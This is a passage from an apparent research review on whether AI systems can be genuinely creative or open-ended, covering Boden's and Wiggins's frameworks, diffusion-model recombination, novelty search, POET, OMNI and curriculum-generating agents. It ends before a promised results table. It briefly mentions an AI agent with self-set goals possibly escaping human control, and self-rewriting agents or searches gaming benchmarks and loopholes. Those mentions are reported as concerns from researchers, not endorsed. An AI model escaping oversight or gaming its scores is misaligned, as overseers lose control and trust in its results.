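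Gualtiero Piccinini and other philosophers had argued years earlier that a mechanism's own organisation determines what it computes, with no need for an interpreter. Lerchner uses the melody example against this view. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, object that somebody still has to choose which physical states to count and where the system ends. They trace Lerchner's argument to John Searle, who argued in 1980 that a person could follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. They also connect it to the argument from organisms, because they think internal states have significance of their own only in something like a metabolism. This may not avoid their own objection, since biologists also have to decide where an organism ends, for example whether to include the bacteria in its gut.

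### The functionalist replies

Functionalists hold that a goal is defined by the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Some object that an AI's standards aren't its own because they were installed. The simplest functionalist reply is that evolution and upbringing installed human standards too. Nobody chose to feel hunger or picked their first language, so if installed standards don't count as one's own, people have no standards of their own either.

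A defender of the argument from organisms can answer that an organism's goals are its own because they serve its survival, whatever their history. This answer drops the origin test and relies only on self-maintenance. It works well for hunger but less well for the standards that matter in science and art, because a mathematician's preference for short proofs doesn't help anyone survive. Even within biology, self-sacrifice is a problem for this answer. Jaeger accepts that organisms sometimes sacrifice themselves and explains most cases by the benefit to offspring, relatives or others of their species. In those cases the goal doesn't serve the organism's own upkeep, which was supposed to be what makes things matter to it.

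Another reply is that self-maintenance matters but is not beyond computation. Antikythera's *Survival*, a chapter of an online book on intelligence, describes life as inherently computational. It argues that open-ended evolution requires a machine that can build a copy of itself from instructions, of the kind the mathematician John von Neumann described, and that any such machine is also a general-purpose computer. Charlie Munford agrees with the biologists that all organisms are subjective agents, but suggests that they share a learning algorithm that could also run in non-living machines. Neither argument implies that today's chatbots have goals of their own, since a chatbot doesn't repair the data centre it runs in.

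The most direct reply to the objection about a fixed space of possibilities is that a programmer fixes the format of a robot's camera images but not what appears in front of the camera. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) describes robots that receive only raw sensory data and must learn for themselves which actions their surroundings allow. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) likewise treats these possible actions, called affordances, as something an agent infers from limited sensory input.

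Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp, but it would also discover that the block can move to the left. It can't tell which discovery is useful until the coconut breaks, so they think only blind luck could get it through several such steps. This is a real difficulty, but a crow solving a puzzle in several steps faces it too. Jaeger and colleagues propose that organisms cope by playing competing strategies against one another, in a process much like natural selection. Programs can do that too. The disagreement then depends on the further claim that an organism's goals, actions and opportunities create one another in a circular way that no algorithm can fully capture.

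López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, offer a way round the circularity. They accept that a single sequential program can't model this kind of self-reference, but argue that a group of communicating automata can, and give a formal equivalence between the two. They also conclude that life goes beyond conventional computation. An ordinary computer can simulate any finite group of ordinary programs that exchange messages, so their result supports the claim that computation in a broad sense can model this self-reference, but gives less support to the claim that today's computers can.

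### Judging the output or the maker

Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, think much of the disagreement comes from using the word "creativity" for two things. Functionalist creativity requires only that the output be new, surprising and valuable. Ontological creativity also depends on how the work came about, who made it and how the maker relates to a society. They think agents built on language models have functionalist creativity, though not in its highest form.

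For the ontological kind, Franceschelli and Musolesi find three gaps, all of which they trace to a lack of consciousness. First, the agents work on problems that others give them and have no intrinsic interest in a task, so they fail the initiative test. Second, what happens in one session doesn't change the underlying model, which limits revision. Third, the agents have no personality or intentions. An agent may choose its next action, but it can't refuse to generate a response. This third gap is less clear than the other two, because a chatbot can decline a request, and it isn't obvious why refusing should require giving no response at all.

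They aren't sure that anyone should close these gaps. An agent that really enjoyed its work might choose something useless or escape human control, and one that set its own goals and rewards might stop being a helpful tool. They recommend pursuing functionalist creativity, which doesn't require machines to have motives.

Yong Zeng takes a position between the two in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*. A creative machine doesn't need consciousness, and people may assign its intention from outside, but it has to take part in a repeated cycle of changing a situation and learning from the result. Zeng divides this into ten requirements:

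1. represent its environment;
2. perceive it within limits that it can revise;
3. identify conflicts, meaning whatever is blocked, missing or unstable;
4. intervene;
5. observe the consequences;
6. update its knowledge and its picture of the environment;
7. redraw the limits of what it considers;
8. build large structures out of local steps;
9. include ethical and social values in what it considers;
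10. support a good shared life with people.

Zeng illustrates many of these requirements with software that divides a shape into small four-sided pieces for engineering calculations. The program checks a stretch of the boundary, detects a region it can't divide, cuts off a piece and then works with the new boundary. A narrow program can partly meet requirements that sound ambitious, so Zeng treats them as a matter of degree.

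The hardest requirements for current AI are identifying conflicts and redrawing limits. Zeng observes that prompts often define the conflicts for a language model, that people supply the research frame for automated science, and that agents that rewrite themselves may only be trying to score well on a benchmark. These are versions of the initiative and revision tests. The last two requirements are different in kind, because a machine could form and revise its own standards and still be bad for people. That would be a good reason to object to the machine, but its standards would still be its own.

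### Which disputes evidence could settle

No experiment can decide whether an inherited standard counts as a system's own, because that depends on what "own" means. Initiative is easier to study, and researchers have started to give agents free time or a choice of goals. A tester can check whether an agent returns to the same goal after a restart or with reworded instructions.

To test whether a system revises a standard in response to reasons, a researcher could give it a standard for ranking programs and then raise two objections with equal insistence, one showing that the standard rewards cheating and the other irrelevant. A system that responds to reasons should change the standard only after the relevant objection and keep the change in later tasks. If it gives way to both objections, it is merely suggestible. Some search systems already alter their evaluators during a run, but if they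 keep only the alterations that raise a fixed outer score, they haven't revised that score.

The claim about new uses can also be tested, provided its defenders say beforehand which uses of an engine block are implicit in a particular robot's program and training. If the robot then found a different use, the claim would be false for that robot. Otherwise, they could say afterwards that any use the robot found had been implicit.

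It is much harder to test whether anything matters to a machine. Roli and colleagues concede that experiments may not be able to distinguish real agency from a sophisticated imitation, and they defend their account mainly by arguing that it explains more. They expect laboratory tests of how organisms maintain and repair themselves, but such tests wouldn't show that things can matter only to a system that maintains itself. Lerchner rules out behaviour as evidence of experience and wants researchers to check whether a machine has the physical dynamics that experience requires. Lerchner argues that they can do this without a complete theory of consciousness, but they would still need to know which dynamics to look for, and Lerchner doesn't specify them.

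## What recombination can and cannot produce

The first premise of the case against generative AI is that a model recombines parts and patterns from its training data. How much this rules out depends on what recombination can produce, and much of the research on that question uses Margaret Boden's terms.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), describes three ways of arriving at a surprising idea. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within a conceptual space, the set of artifacts that given concepts and rules can express. Writing a new sonnet is an example. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, allowing ideas that were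 impossible under the old rules.

Combination is the easiest kind of creativity to program but, in Boden's view, very hard to program well. A computer can pair ideas endlessly, but a good combination needs a link that makes sense to people. Boden's best example was JAPE, which made puns from templates and a network of more than 30,000 linked items. One of its puns was "low-comotive", for a depressed train. Boden thought that giving a computer the knowledge behind one of Jane Austen's jokes would take forever. Language models have since learned a lot of this knowledge from text, which removes much of that obstacle.

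*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) holds that AI can model all three kinds of creativity. The National Humanities Center essay's examples of transformation are art programs that change their own rules at random and sometimes produce pictures that look nothing like their predecessors. Evaluating the pictures was the hard part. Nobody could state aesthetic standards clearly enough for a program to apply, so a person picked the best pictures in each generation.

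Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, turned these ideas into a formal model. It starts from a universe $U$ that contains every possible concept, finished or unfinished. Rules $R$ pick out the conceptual space $C$, rules $T$ determine how a creator moves around, and rules $E$ score what the creator finds:

$$C=[\![R]\!](U),\qquad \text{output}=[\![E]\!]\big(\langle\!\langle R,T,E\rangle\!\rangle^{\diamond}(\{\top\})\big)$$

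The double brackets turn rules into a runnable search. It starts with the empty concept $\top$, repeatedly applies the rules for moving (the diamond), and outputs whatever $E$ scores highly enough.

For folk tunes, $R$ might require sixteen bars in a major key, $T$ might allow a composer to change one note at a time, and $E$ might favour tunes that are easy to sing. Two composers who share $R$ but not $T$ work in the same style by different methods. A method may never reach some tunes that the style allows. For example, a composer who undoes every change that makes a tune harder to sing will get stuck at a tune that no single-note change improves, even if much better tunes exist. Wiggins points out that a discovery inside a space can be so hard to reach that it matters more than many changes to the rules.

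### Changing the rules as a search

In Wiggins's model, $R$ and $T$ are strings in a formal language. Another search can therefore treat whole rule sets as its concepts, moving from one to the next and scoring each, perhaps by the artifacts it leads to. Wiggins treats transformation as exploration at this higher level.

The AI researcher Alan Bundy made a similar point about rugby in a comment on the National Humanities Center essay. A team that finds a new tactic is exploring the game under its current rules. When the sport's governing board rewrites the rules to make scrums safer, it transforms the game but also explores a "meta-space" of possible rules. Bundy adds that with computers, a programmer has usually built the meta-space and so has already done the hard part of the transformation. A space that served as its own meta-space might avoid this problem, because exploring it would also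 change it.

A critic therefore has to say which rules a given system can't change, or who supplied the rules for changing them, rather than claim that AI only searches while people transform.

In *Universe of Thoughts*, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025) made language models search over rules in a limited sense. Their procedure separates a problem's fixed requirements from its changeable assumptions. The model then proposes different assumptions and solves the problem under them. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, this procedure did best at designing traffic control for a one-lane bridge and an electricity tariff, though the test used only ten outputs per method and task. On 100 tasks of proposing scientific hypotheses, with a different model, a procedure that kept the rules fixed did best, winning 32.7% of pairwise comparisons against 25.5% for the next best method. Neither result refutes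 the fourth premise, that generative AI can't make a lasting change to its concepts, because the model expresses its new assumptions in its existing vocabulary and its weights stay the same.

Ventura, in *A Process-centric Analysis of Modern Generative AI As Computational Creativity*, looks for Wiggins's parts in the bare model. The token vocabulary and the way tokens fit together serve as $R$, and the trained network serves as $T$. The model has no $E$ that can inspect a finished artifact and reject it, though training does bias the network toward likely outputs. Because people choose the training data and the objective, Ventura concludes that current systems cannot invent new concepts or new aesthetic measures. A loop such as FunSearch supplies the missing evaluator, but people still write that evaluator.

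### How an image model makes a mosaic

A particularly exact account of recombination in a generative model concerns diffusion models, which many image generators use. In training, a network learns to remove noise that has been added to images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from a puzzle. A network that learned this task perfectly could only reproduce its training images. At noise level $t$, the ideal network adjusts a noisy image $x$ using the direction

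$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{y\in D}\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y-x\right)W_t(y\mid x)$$

where $D$ is the set of training images, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases, and $W_t(y\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ is a noisy version of $y$. Every training image pulls on $x$, and the likelier ones pull harder. As $x$ approaches one of them, that image becomes likelier still and pulls harder still, until $x$ lands on it. An original picture can only come from a network that falls short of this ideal.

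Convolutional networks, a common type for images, fall short because they compute the change to each pixel only from a patch of surrounding pixels, and they do the same computation everywhere in the image. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible noise remover under those two restrictions. Its formula is the same except that each pixel gets its own probabilities, over training patches instead of whole images. One part of the picture can then come to match a patch from one training image while a distant part matches a patch from another. In the finished picture, every pixel matches the centre of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings.

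Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of three pixels by three. The only condition on a finished picture is that each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. A single black dot on white fails, but stripes at least two pixels wide pass. On a 32-by-32 grid whose opposite edges join up, vertical stripes alone give about 4.9 million pictures that meet the condition, none of which has a grey pixel.

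Kamb and Ganguli then compared their formulas with trained networks on small images of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. They fitted the patch size to each network and started the formulas and the network from the same noise. The median $r^2$, roughly the share of the variation in the network's pixels that the theory accounts for, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across networks and datasets. The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, including trousers with three legs. Late in the process, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels across, so a leg can start to form in one part of the picture regardless of how many legs there are already.

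This is strong evidence for premise 1, but only for small convolutional networks. Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one such model the median fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory that the model only copies whole training images. Its pictures often looked like the predicted mosaic with a recognisable object carved out of it. Kamb and Ganguli leave a full theory of attention to future work.

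### Connections that a language model has to plan

In text, a model may also be bad at recombining. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a riddle that asks what kind of shoes spies wear. The answer, "sneakers", comes last, but whoever makes up the riddle has to think of it first.

They built four small tasks that need this sort of planning and that a program can mark. In Sibling Discovery, a hidden network links "parent" symbols to their "children", and each training example gives two children followed by the parent they share. The model has to produce new examples that are correct. Triangle Discovery asks for three symbols that all have links to one another. In Circle Construction and Line Construction, the model writes a jumbled list of links that would form a circle or a line if somebody put them in order. The score is

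$$\frac{\text{number of distinct outputs that are correct and not in the training data}}{\text{number of outputs}}$$

Nagarajan and colleagues expected next-token training to do badly because it makes the end of each example too easy. A model that has seen both siblings can look up the parent they share, so it never learns to choose the parent first. Instead, it has to learn which siblings go together. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

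The experiments largely supported this. Gemma, a Google model with two billion parameters, scored nearly five times as high on the two discovery tasks when it was trained to predict all the tokens of an example at once, and it copied less from its training data. In a separate test, the researchers attached a meaningless string of characters to each training example and used new strings when generating. This produced varied outputs even when the model always picked the most likely token, and the researchers don't fully understand why.

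The multi-token objective gave the model no new symbols, so at least some of the poor recombination came from how the model learned rather than from a shortage of material. But the tasks are tiny and don't test transformational creativity. In a similar comparison on news summaries, variety increased only slightly. The team also trained only on examples, without the reinforcement learning that developers of newer models rely on.

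### Variety and sameness

A model that can produce an enormous range of combinations may still keep producing the same few. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models repeat themselves when answering open-ended requests, and that different models give similar answers. Switching models may therefore add less variety than expected.

*Cultural Alien Sampler* (Artiles, Yakura and colleagues) measured repetition in a program that makes art by adding concepts such as "rabbit" or "machinery" to a pool and turning a selection of them into an image. When GPT-4o chose concepts from a list of 3,500, an average of 59% of its choices also appeared in its other runs. When it could choose any concept, the figure rose to 74.3%. In runs of 200 rounds, this unrestricted version had almost stopped exploring new areas by round 25.

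Their alternative looks for combinations that are coherent but atypical. It uses two small models trained on data about paintings. One learns which concepts occur together in a single painting, and the other learns which occur anywhere in the same artist's work. The program draws $N=256$ candidates from the first model, ranks them by likelihood under both, with rank 1 as the likeliest, and picks the candidate with the highest score:

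$$(1-\beta)(N-r_{\text{painting}})-\beta(N-r_{\text{artist}})$$

With $\beta$ at 0.85, most of the weight is on being unusual for an artist. Much of the coherence presumably comes from drawing the candidates from the painting model.

A hundred people then compared images in pairs, half of them judging originality and half harmony. On harmony, the sampler clearly beat GPT-4o, with relative scores of 0.147 and −0.077. On originality, it scored 0.050, against 0.018 for GPT-4o and 0.055 for art students who chose the concepts themselves. None of the originality differences was statistically significant, although the paper's introduction says that the sampler beat GPT-4o on both criteria. The sampler kept finding new territory until about round 100. Random choice did so until round 130, but people rated its images worst on both criteria, so more variety did not bring higher ratings. Artiles and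 colleagues accept that their method can't go beyond its vocabulary of 3,500 concepts and that a fully open-ended system would have to expand it.

*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on 1,859 programming problems. Most require code that combines different fields, such as data processing and graph algorithms. The other 551 test exploration by forbidding the obvious solution, for example by banning an operator. The score multiplies correctness by distance from reference programs, so routine answers score low and broken ones score zero. The score's rankings agreed fairly well with those of human experts (correlation 0.78).

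Larger models were much better at combining but only slightly better, if at all, at exploring. In one family of models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones solved more problems, but their programs were no further from the reference programs and sometimes closer. Some of the small models' apparent novelty may come from programs that don't work, since the average distance seems to include them. Letting a model reason at length before answering helped with exploration but hardly at all with combination. Using AlphaEvolve to search for better prompts also helped, raising a small Gemini model's combination score from 0.509 to 0.605. The tested models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

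### Invention as combination

Another reply to premise 1 is that models do recombine, but so do people. The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that new technologies are combinations of existing ones. A jet engine combines compressors, turbines and combustion chambers. But Arthur also says that technologies harness natural phenomena, so discovering new phenomena gives inventors more to work with. Nobody could have built an MRI scanner by rearranging older machines without knowing how atomic nuclei behave in a magnetic field. On this account, inventors do more than recombine because they also draw on observations of the world, which an AI system connected to a laboratory could also make.

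Ida Momennejad and Roberta Raileanu go further in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* and build combination into the definition of open-endedness. They start with a finite set $P$ of primitives, which are basic units such as an object, a comparison or a retrieval from memory. A set of operators, here called $O$, combines them, for example by sequencing or repeating steps. The closure $\mathcal{L}(P,O)$ is everything a system can reach by applying the operators repeatedly to the primitives and to earlier results. They define open-endedness as the capacity to search this closure, provided that the closure offers an unbounded range of solutions across different worlds.

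One operator that can be applied to its own results is enough to make the closure infinite. The paper's example is the natural numbers, built by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1. Because infinity is easy to get, the paper also requires the set of primitives to be as small as possible and the closure to be useful. Its best biological example is the immune system, which assembles a huge variety of antibodies from a limited set of gene segments, including antibodies against germs the body has never encountered.

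If this definition is right, open-endedness does not need more than recombination, and premise 5 is wrong. The paper proposes a training method and several measures of progress but tests none of them. It also does not fully explain how a system gets new primitives. The main way is to wrap a frequently used combination into a single unit, which makes the combination easier to reuse, but the closure already contained it.

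### A melody, zero and a proof

A new melody is an easy case for recombination. Eight pitches and sixteen notes of equal length allow $8^{16}$ possible tunes, about 281 trillion. They include good tunes that nobody has written and far more dull ones. A composer or a model needs a way to find the good tunes but doesn't need new notes. Recombination cannot produce a tune only if it requires something outside the available elements, such as a quarter tone in a notation that has no sign for it.

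Zero is harder to produce, and Momennejad and Raileanu's example avoids the difficulty by including zero from the start. Suppose the stock contains only the number 1 and addition. Every sum of positive numbers is positive, so adding never produces zero. With subtraction, people can write 3 − 3, but the expression has no value until somebody decides it has one. People used a mark for an empty place in written numbers long before 628, when the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta gave rules for calculating with zero.

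In a richer language, however, existing words can describe zero as the number that leaves every other number unchanged when added to it. Whether zero is a recombination therefore depends on whether the basic units are numbers or words. Anyone who believes that all invention is recombination can always choose smaller units. At the level of letters, every possible book is a recombination, but the theory then rules nothing out. Premise 1 has the same weakness. A language model works with tokens, which can spell out any text, so at that level the premise is true but excludes no idea that people can write down. In practice, the limit is how likely the model is to write a given idea.

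Describing zero is also only part of inventing it. People had to give up the assumption that a number counts something, and then rework the rules of arithmetic, including those for division. A model might describe zero correctly without making any such change to the way it works, which is the subject of premise 4.

Familiar steps can be combined to prove that no fraction equals $\sqrt 2$. The proof uses two known facts: every fraction has a lowest form, and a whole number is even if its square is even. If $\sqrt 2=a/b$ in lowest form, then $a^2=2b^2$, so $a$ is even and equals $2c$ for some whole number $c$. That gives $b^2=2c^2$, so $b$ is even too. Both numbers can then be divided by 2, which contradicts the assumption that $a/b$ was in lowest form.

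Any formal proof recombines axioms using fixed rules of inference. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 therefore don't refute premise 1, though they make it look much less damaging. A definition is an abbreviation, so mathematicians could write a proof out without any new ones. But the full version might be too long for anyone to find, so in practice a proof can depend on a new concept. Recombination under fixed axioms can't change the axioms, which is why Zahavy chose general relativity as the test case.

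Premise 1 by itself shows only that a system's output lies within the closure of its basic units and operations. To show that the system isn't open-ended, a critic also has to say what those units are and argue that the search among them will stop producing anything new. That can happen even in a very large closure, as it did in Tierra. Whether it happens depends on how the system searches and whether it can add to its units.

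## Searching without a fixed objective

Most search programs score each candidate by how close it comes to a goal, then build on the best ones. This works well when higher-scoring candidates lead to the goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley built a maze to show what happens when they don't.

### The deceptive maze and novelty search

A simulated robot has a fixed time to get from one point in a maze to another. A small neural network controls it, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT randomly changes the network over many generations, breeding from the best robots. In the ordinary version, the best robots are those that finish closest to the goal, measured in a straight line. But the maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal, and a robot stuck in one scores well. To find the real route, its descendants would have to move away from the goal for a while, and selection would eliminate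 them for their lower scores. Researchers call an objective like this deceptive.

In 40 runs of up to 250,000 trials each, the ordinary version, which chose parents by score, solved the maze three times. A version that chose them at random solved it four times, so using the score gave no advantage.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, keeps NEAT but ignores the distance to the goal:

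1. Record what each robot did. In the maze, this is just where it finished.
2. Compare that with the other robots in the population and with an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time.
3. Score the robot by its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

4. Breed from the robots with the highest scores, and add any robot above a threshold to the archive.

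Suppose $k$ is 2 and a robot's nearest neighbours finished 1 and 3 units away. Its novelty is the average distance, 2. In a corridor that no robot has reached before, the neighbours might be 6 and 8 units away, for a novelty of 7. The first robot to enter a dead end scores well, but later arrivals score less and less, so the search moves on. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 trials on average. It also made a two-legged robot walk farther, averaging 4.0 metres in 15 seconds against 2.9 for the ordinary version.

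Some of the archived robots turned out to be stepping stones, artifacts valuable for what they later make possible. Scoring by distance to the goal misses stepping stones that lie in the wrong direction.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does not directly reward performance. A walking robot can score as highly for falling over in a new way as for walking well. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) combine variety with quality in the MAP-Elites algorithm. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and the features that should vary between designs, such as height and weight. The features define a grid, and each cell holds the fastest robot found so far with that height and weight.

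The algorithm starts by placing random designs in their cells. It then picks an occupied cell at random, copies its design with a random change, and measures the new robot. The new robot takes its cell if the cell is empty or holds a slower robot. For example, a change to a short robot might produce a tall one that moves at 3 metres per second. If the fastest tall robot moves at only 2, the new robot replaces it, even if some short robot reaches 5. The short parent was then a stepping stone to a faster tall robot.

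Researchers call this family of methods quality diversity. A grid with ten heights and ten weights has only 100 cells, so once they are full, the search can improve designs but can't discover a new kind. The search also works on a single problem that somebody posed at the start.

### Evolving the problems too

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a system that invents problems while it solves them. Each problem is a two-dimensional obstacle course, and each course has its own two-legged walker with a neural network for a brain. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats these steps:

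1. **Make new courses.** It randomly changes the settings of existing courses, such as the height of stumps or the width of gaps, provided their walkers score at least 200.
2. **Filter them.** A new course must meet a minimal criterion, which is that its starting walker scores between 50 and 300. Harder and easier courses drop out, and the most novel of the rest take priority.
3. **Train.** Each walker practises on its own course.
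4. **Transfer.** The system tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

POET solved courses that its own training method couldn't solve alone. On three of these courses, the best of five direct attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, well below the 230 needed to solve a course. These walkers learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because falling loses them 100 points. Another comparison trained walkers on steadily harder courses leading up to a target course, with as much training as POET had used. This often worked for the easier targets but consistently failed on the harder ones. Both comparisons used courses that POET had already solved, so they don't show that POET would do better on a course someone else chose.

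The original POET also ran out of new problems. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) measured this by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that the system later solved. The count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, because the few obstacle settings limited how much the courses could vary. The enhanced version generates the ground with a small neural network that can grow more complex, so in theory it can produce any landscape. Its count rose slightly more slowly after 30,000 rounds, as harder courses took longer to learn, but was still rising after 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

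This is some evidence against the premise that open-endedness needs more than recombination under supplied standards, since the walking score and the limits of 50 and 300 never changed. But the evidence covers a finite period, and Wang and colleagues expect that a world made of obstacle courses will eventually produce nothing new.

### Novelty is cheap

How well novelty search works depends heavily on the environment. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could score well for novelty by wandering outside, without getting better at solving the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only five of 100 runs, compared with two for ordinary objective-based search.

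The search's success also depends on what the designer counts as a difference. In the walled maze, Lehman and Stanley also described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so robots in opposite corners could look identical. The number of successful runs fell from 39 out of 40 to 11.

Wang and colleagues tried to take this choice away from the designer. Their measure says two courses differ if they rank the walkers differently. Suppose three walkers have normalised ranks of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on flat ground. One of them walks with a leg raised, which wastes energy on the flat but helps over stumps, so on a course with stumps the order reverses. The distance between the two courses is

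$$\sqrt{(0.5+0.5)^2+0^2+(-0.5-0.5)^2}\approx 1.41$$

A slightly bumpier course that leaves the ranking unchanged has a distance of zero from flat ground. With the original obstacle settings, this measure produced courses as varied and difficult as the hand-made measure did, but required about 82% more computation. It needs no information about stumps or gaps, but it doesn't show whether a change in ranking matters.

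Difficulty is not a good enough filter either. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that a household robot could spend forever learning to arrange the silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement would be new and learnable, but not worth the time. The paper argues that every formula for interestingness so far has had loopholes, which searches end up exploiting.

### Language models as judges of interest

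They proposed asking a language model which tasks are interesting, because such models learn from text in which people constantly describe what they find interesting or boring. In OMNI, the program first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. It then shows the model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which others are interesting. Any task the model labels boring becomes a thousand times less likely to come up in training.

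Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 boring variations, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. When tasks were chosen at random, the agent learned four of the 105 possible ones. Choosing tasks by changes in the agent's success rate raised this to 55, and adding GPT-3's judgement raised it to 82, even though the agent then spent less time on the boring tasks. It learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with nine without GPT-3.

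In a second version, GPT-4 invented the tasks for a simulated kitchen and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with two or none when the tasks came from a random generator. This comparison is weaker evidence about interest, because most of the random tasks were too hard.

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had the language model write the worlds as well. Their system starts with three task descriptions and then works in a cycle:

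1. It picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the most similar ones, including some that the agent failed.
2. A language model reads them and describes a new task that should be interesting and learnable.
3. The model writes Python code for the world, the reward and a test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it.
4. A second check compares the task with its nearest relatives in the archive and discards it if the model finds it uninteresting.
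5. An agent trains on the task, starting from the skills learned on the most similar task it has solved.
6. A solved task joins the archive. The model modifies a failed one a limited number of times before storing it as a failure.

In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The model then proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross that too. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks didn't involve pushing. The agents solved 16 tasks and failed six, and the second check rejected one more.

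Faldor and colleagues also let the system generate tasks for 200 rounds without training any agents, and assumed that every task could be solved. The tasks progressed from kicking balls to delivering objects and crossing moving platforms, though none of the starting tasks contained moving objects. To measure variety, they plotted the tasks as points on a grid and counted the squares that contained points. The full system covered significantly more squares than versions without the archive or without the judgements of interest.

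Their other measure is less convincing. It uses the count from Enhanced POET but includes only tasks that a language model judges interesting. The full system did best again, but one of the systems it beat was the same system without its interest judge, so the comparison was scored by a judge similar to the one removed. The test of success also matched human viewers' judgements only 72.7% of the time.

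### Dreaming in Code

The newest of these systems return to a fixed target and use invented worlds to reach it. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) trained an agent to play Craftax, a more complex successor to Crafter. The agent needs to collect resources and make tools and armour to survive the stronger enemies on deeper floors. Agents usually learn the early skills quickly and then stop improving.

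The language model Qwen3-235B writes practice levels as Python programs. Each program can change what the agent starts with, where things are and some of the rules, such as how much damage an enemy does. The system stores the levels in an archive and chooses one to build on by its learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. A level that the agent passes half the time scores 0.25, one it passes 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one it always or never passes scores zero. A parent level must have a success rate of at least 50%, and any existing offspring must all be below 25%. This focuses the search on levels that the agent can handle when it can't yet handle anything built on them.

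The model reads the parent level and the agent's results, describes a new level, and writes its code. One early level gave the agent nearby resources and ready-made workstations for crafting iron armour. When the agent became good at it, the model wrote a version with a larger goal and without that help. Passing a level earns a bonus worth at least twice what the agent typically scores in the ordinary game. Without the bonus, the agent would collect easy points and ignore the level's purpose. A fixed fifth of training takes place in the ordinary game.

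Three of the four baselines selected among Craftax's randomly generated maps, and the fourth was ordinary training. All five methods used the same kind of agent and two billion steps of play, and the researchers tested them on 1,024 unseen worlds. Dreaming in Code averaged 48.55 over eight runs. The best baseline was ordinary training, at 41.59, so selecting maps hadn't helped. The matching step counts don't include the language model's computation.

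The gain averaged 17% but was much larger on some skills. The agent made iron armour in 47% of games, against 15% for the best baseline, and reached the second floor in 32%, against 9%. It defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of games and a gnome archer in 11%, while no baseline agent defeated either.

Mitsides and colleagues then removed or weakened parts of the system to see which mattered:

| Version | Mean score |
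|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Parent level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
| Smaller still (30 billion) | 44.38 |
| Model sets goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| *Ordinary training, for comparison* | 41.59 |
| Model sees neither the parent level nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

The last row is the most useful for judging generative AI. The same model with the same knowledge of the game gave no benefit when it had no information about what the agent had learned. Most of the progress came from the loop around the model. Choosing the parent at random lowered the average by only two points, but the success rate against the gnomes fell below 1%, which suggests that the right stepping stones mattered most for the latest skills.

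The system has two clear limits. The model can adjust Craftax but can't invent mechanics that the game engine doesn't support. A level decided by a coin toss would also keep a learnability of 0.25 forever, even though the agent could learn nothing from it.

### Choosing the next battle from video

A success rate can also miss progress. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes a team in the strategy game StarCraft that outmanoeuvred its opponents but then lost to the last one. The team had never won a battle, so its success rate was zero. A model that can process video reviewed a recording and recommended more practice on the same battle, and the team's win rate rose to about 80%.

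Their method repeats this after every task. The video model receives one recorded battle, the win rate and a list of previous tasks, and names the next task. Another program matches the model's answer to the closest valid option. The options came from 12 maps at up to ten difficulty levels, and each curriculum had 16 tasks. The researchers then gave each team some training on three maps it hadn't seen. The table shows the final win rates, averaged over five runs.

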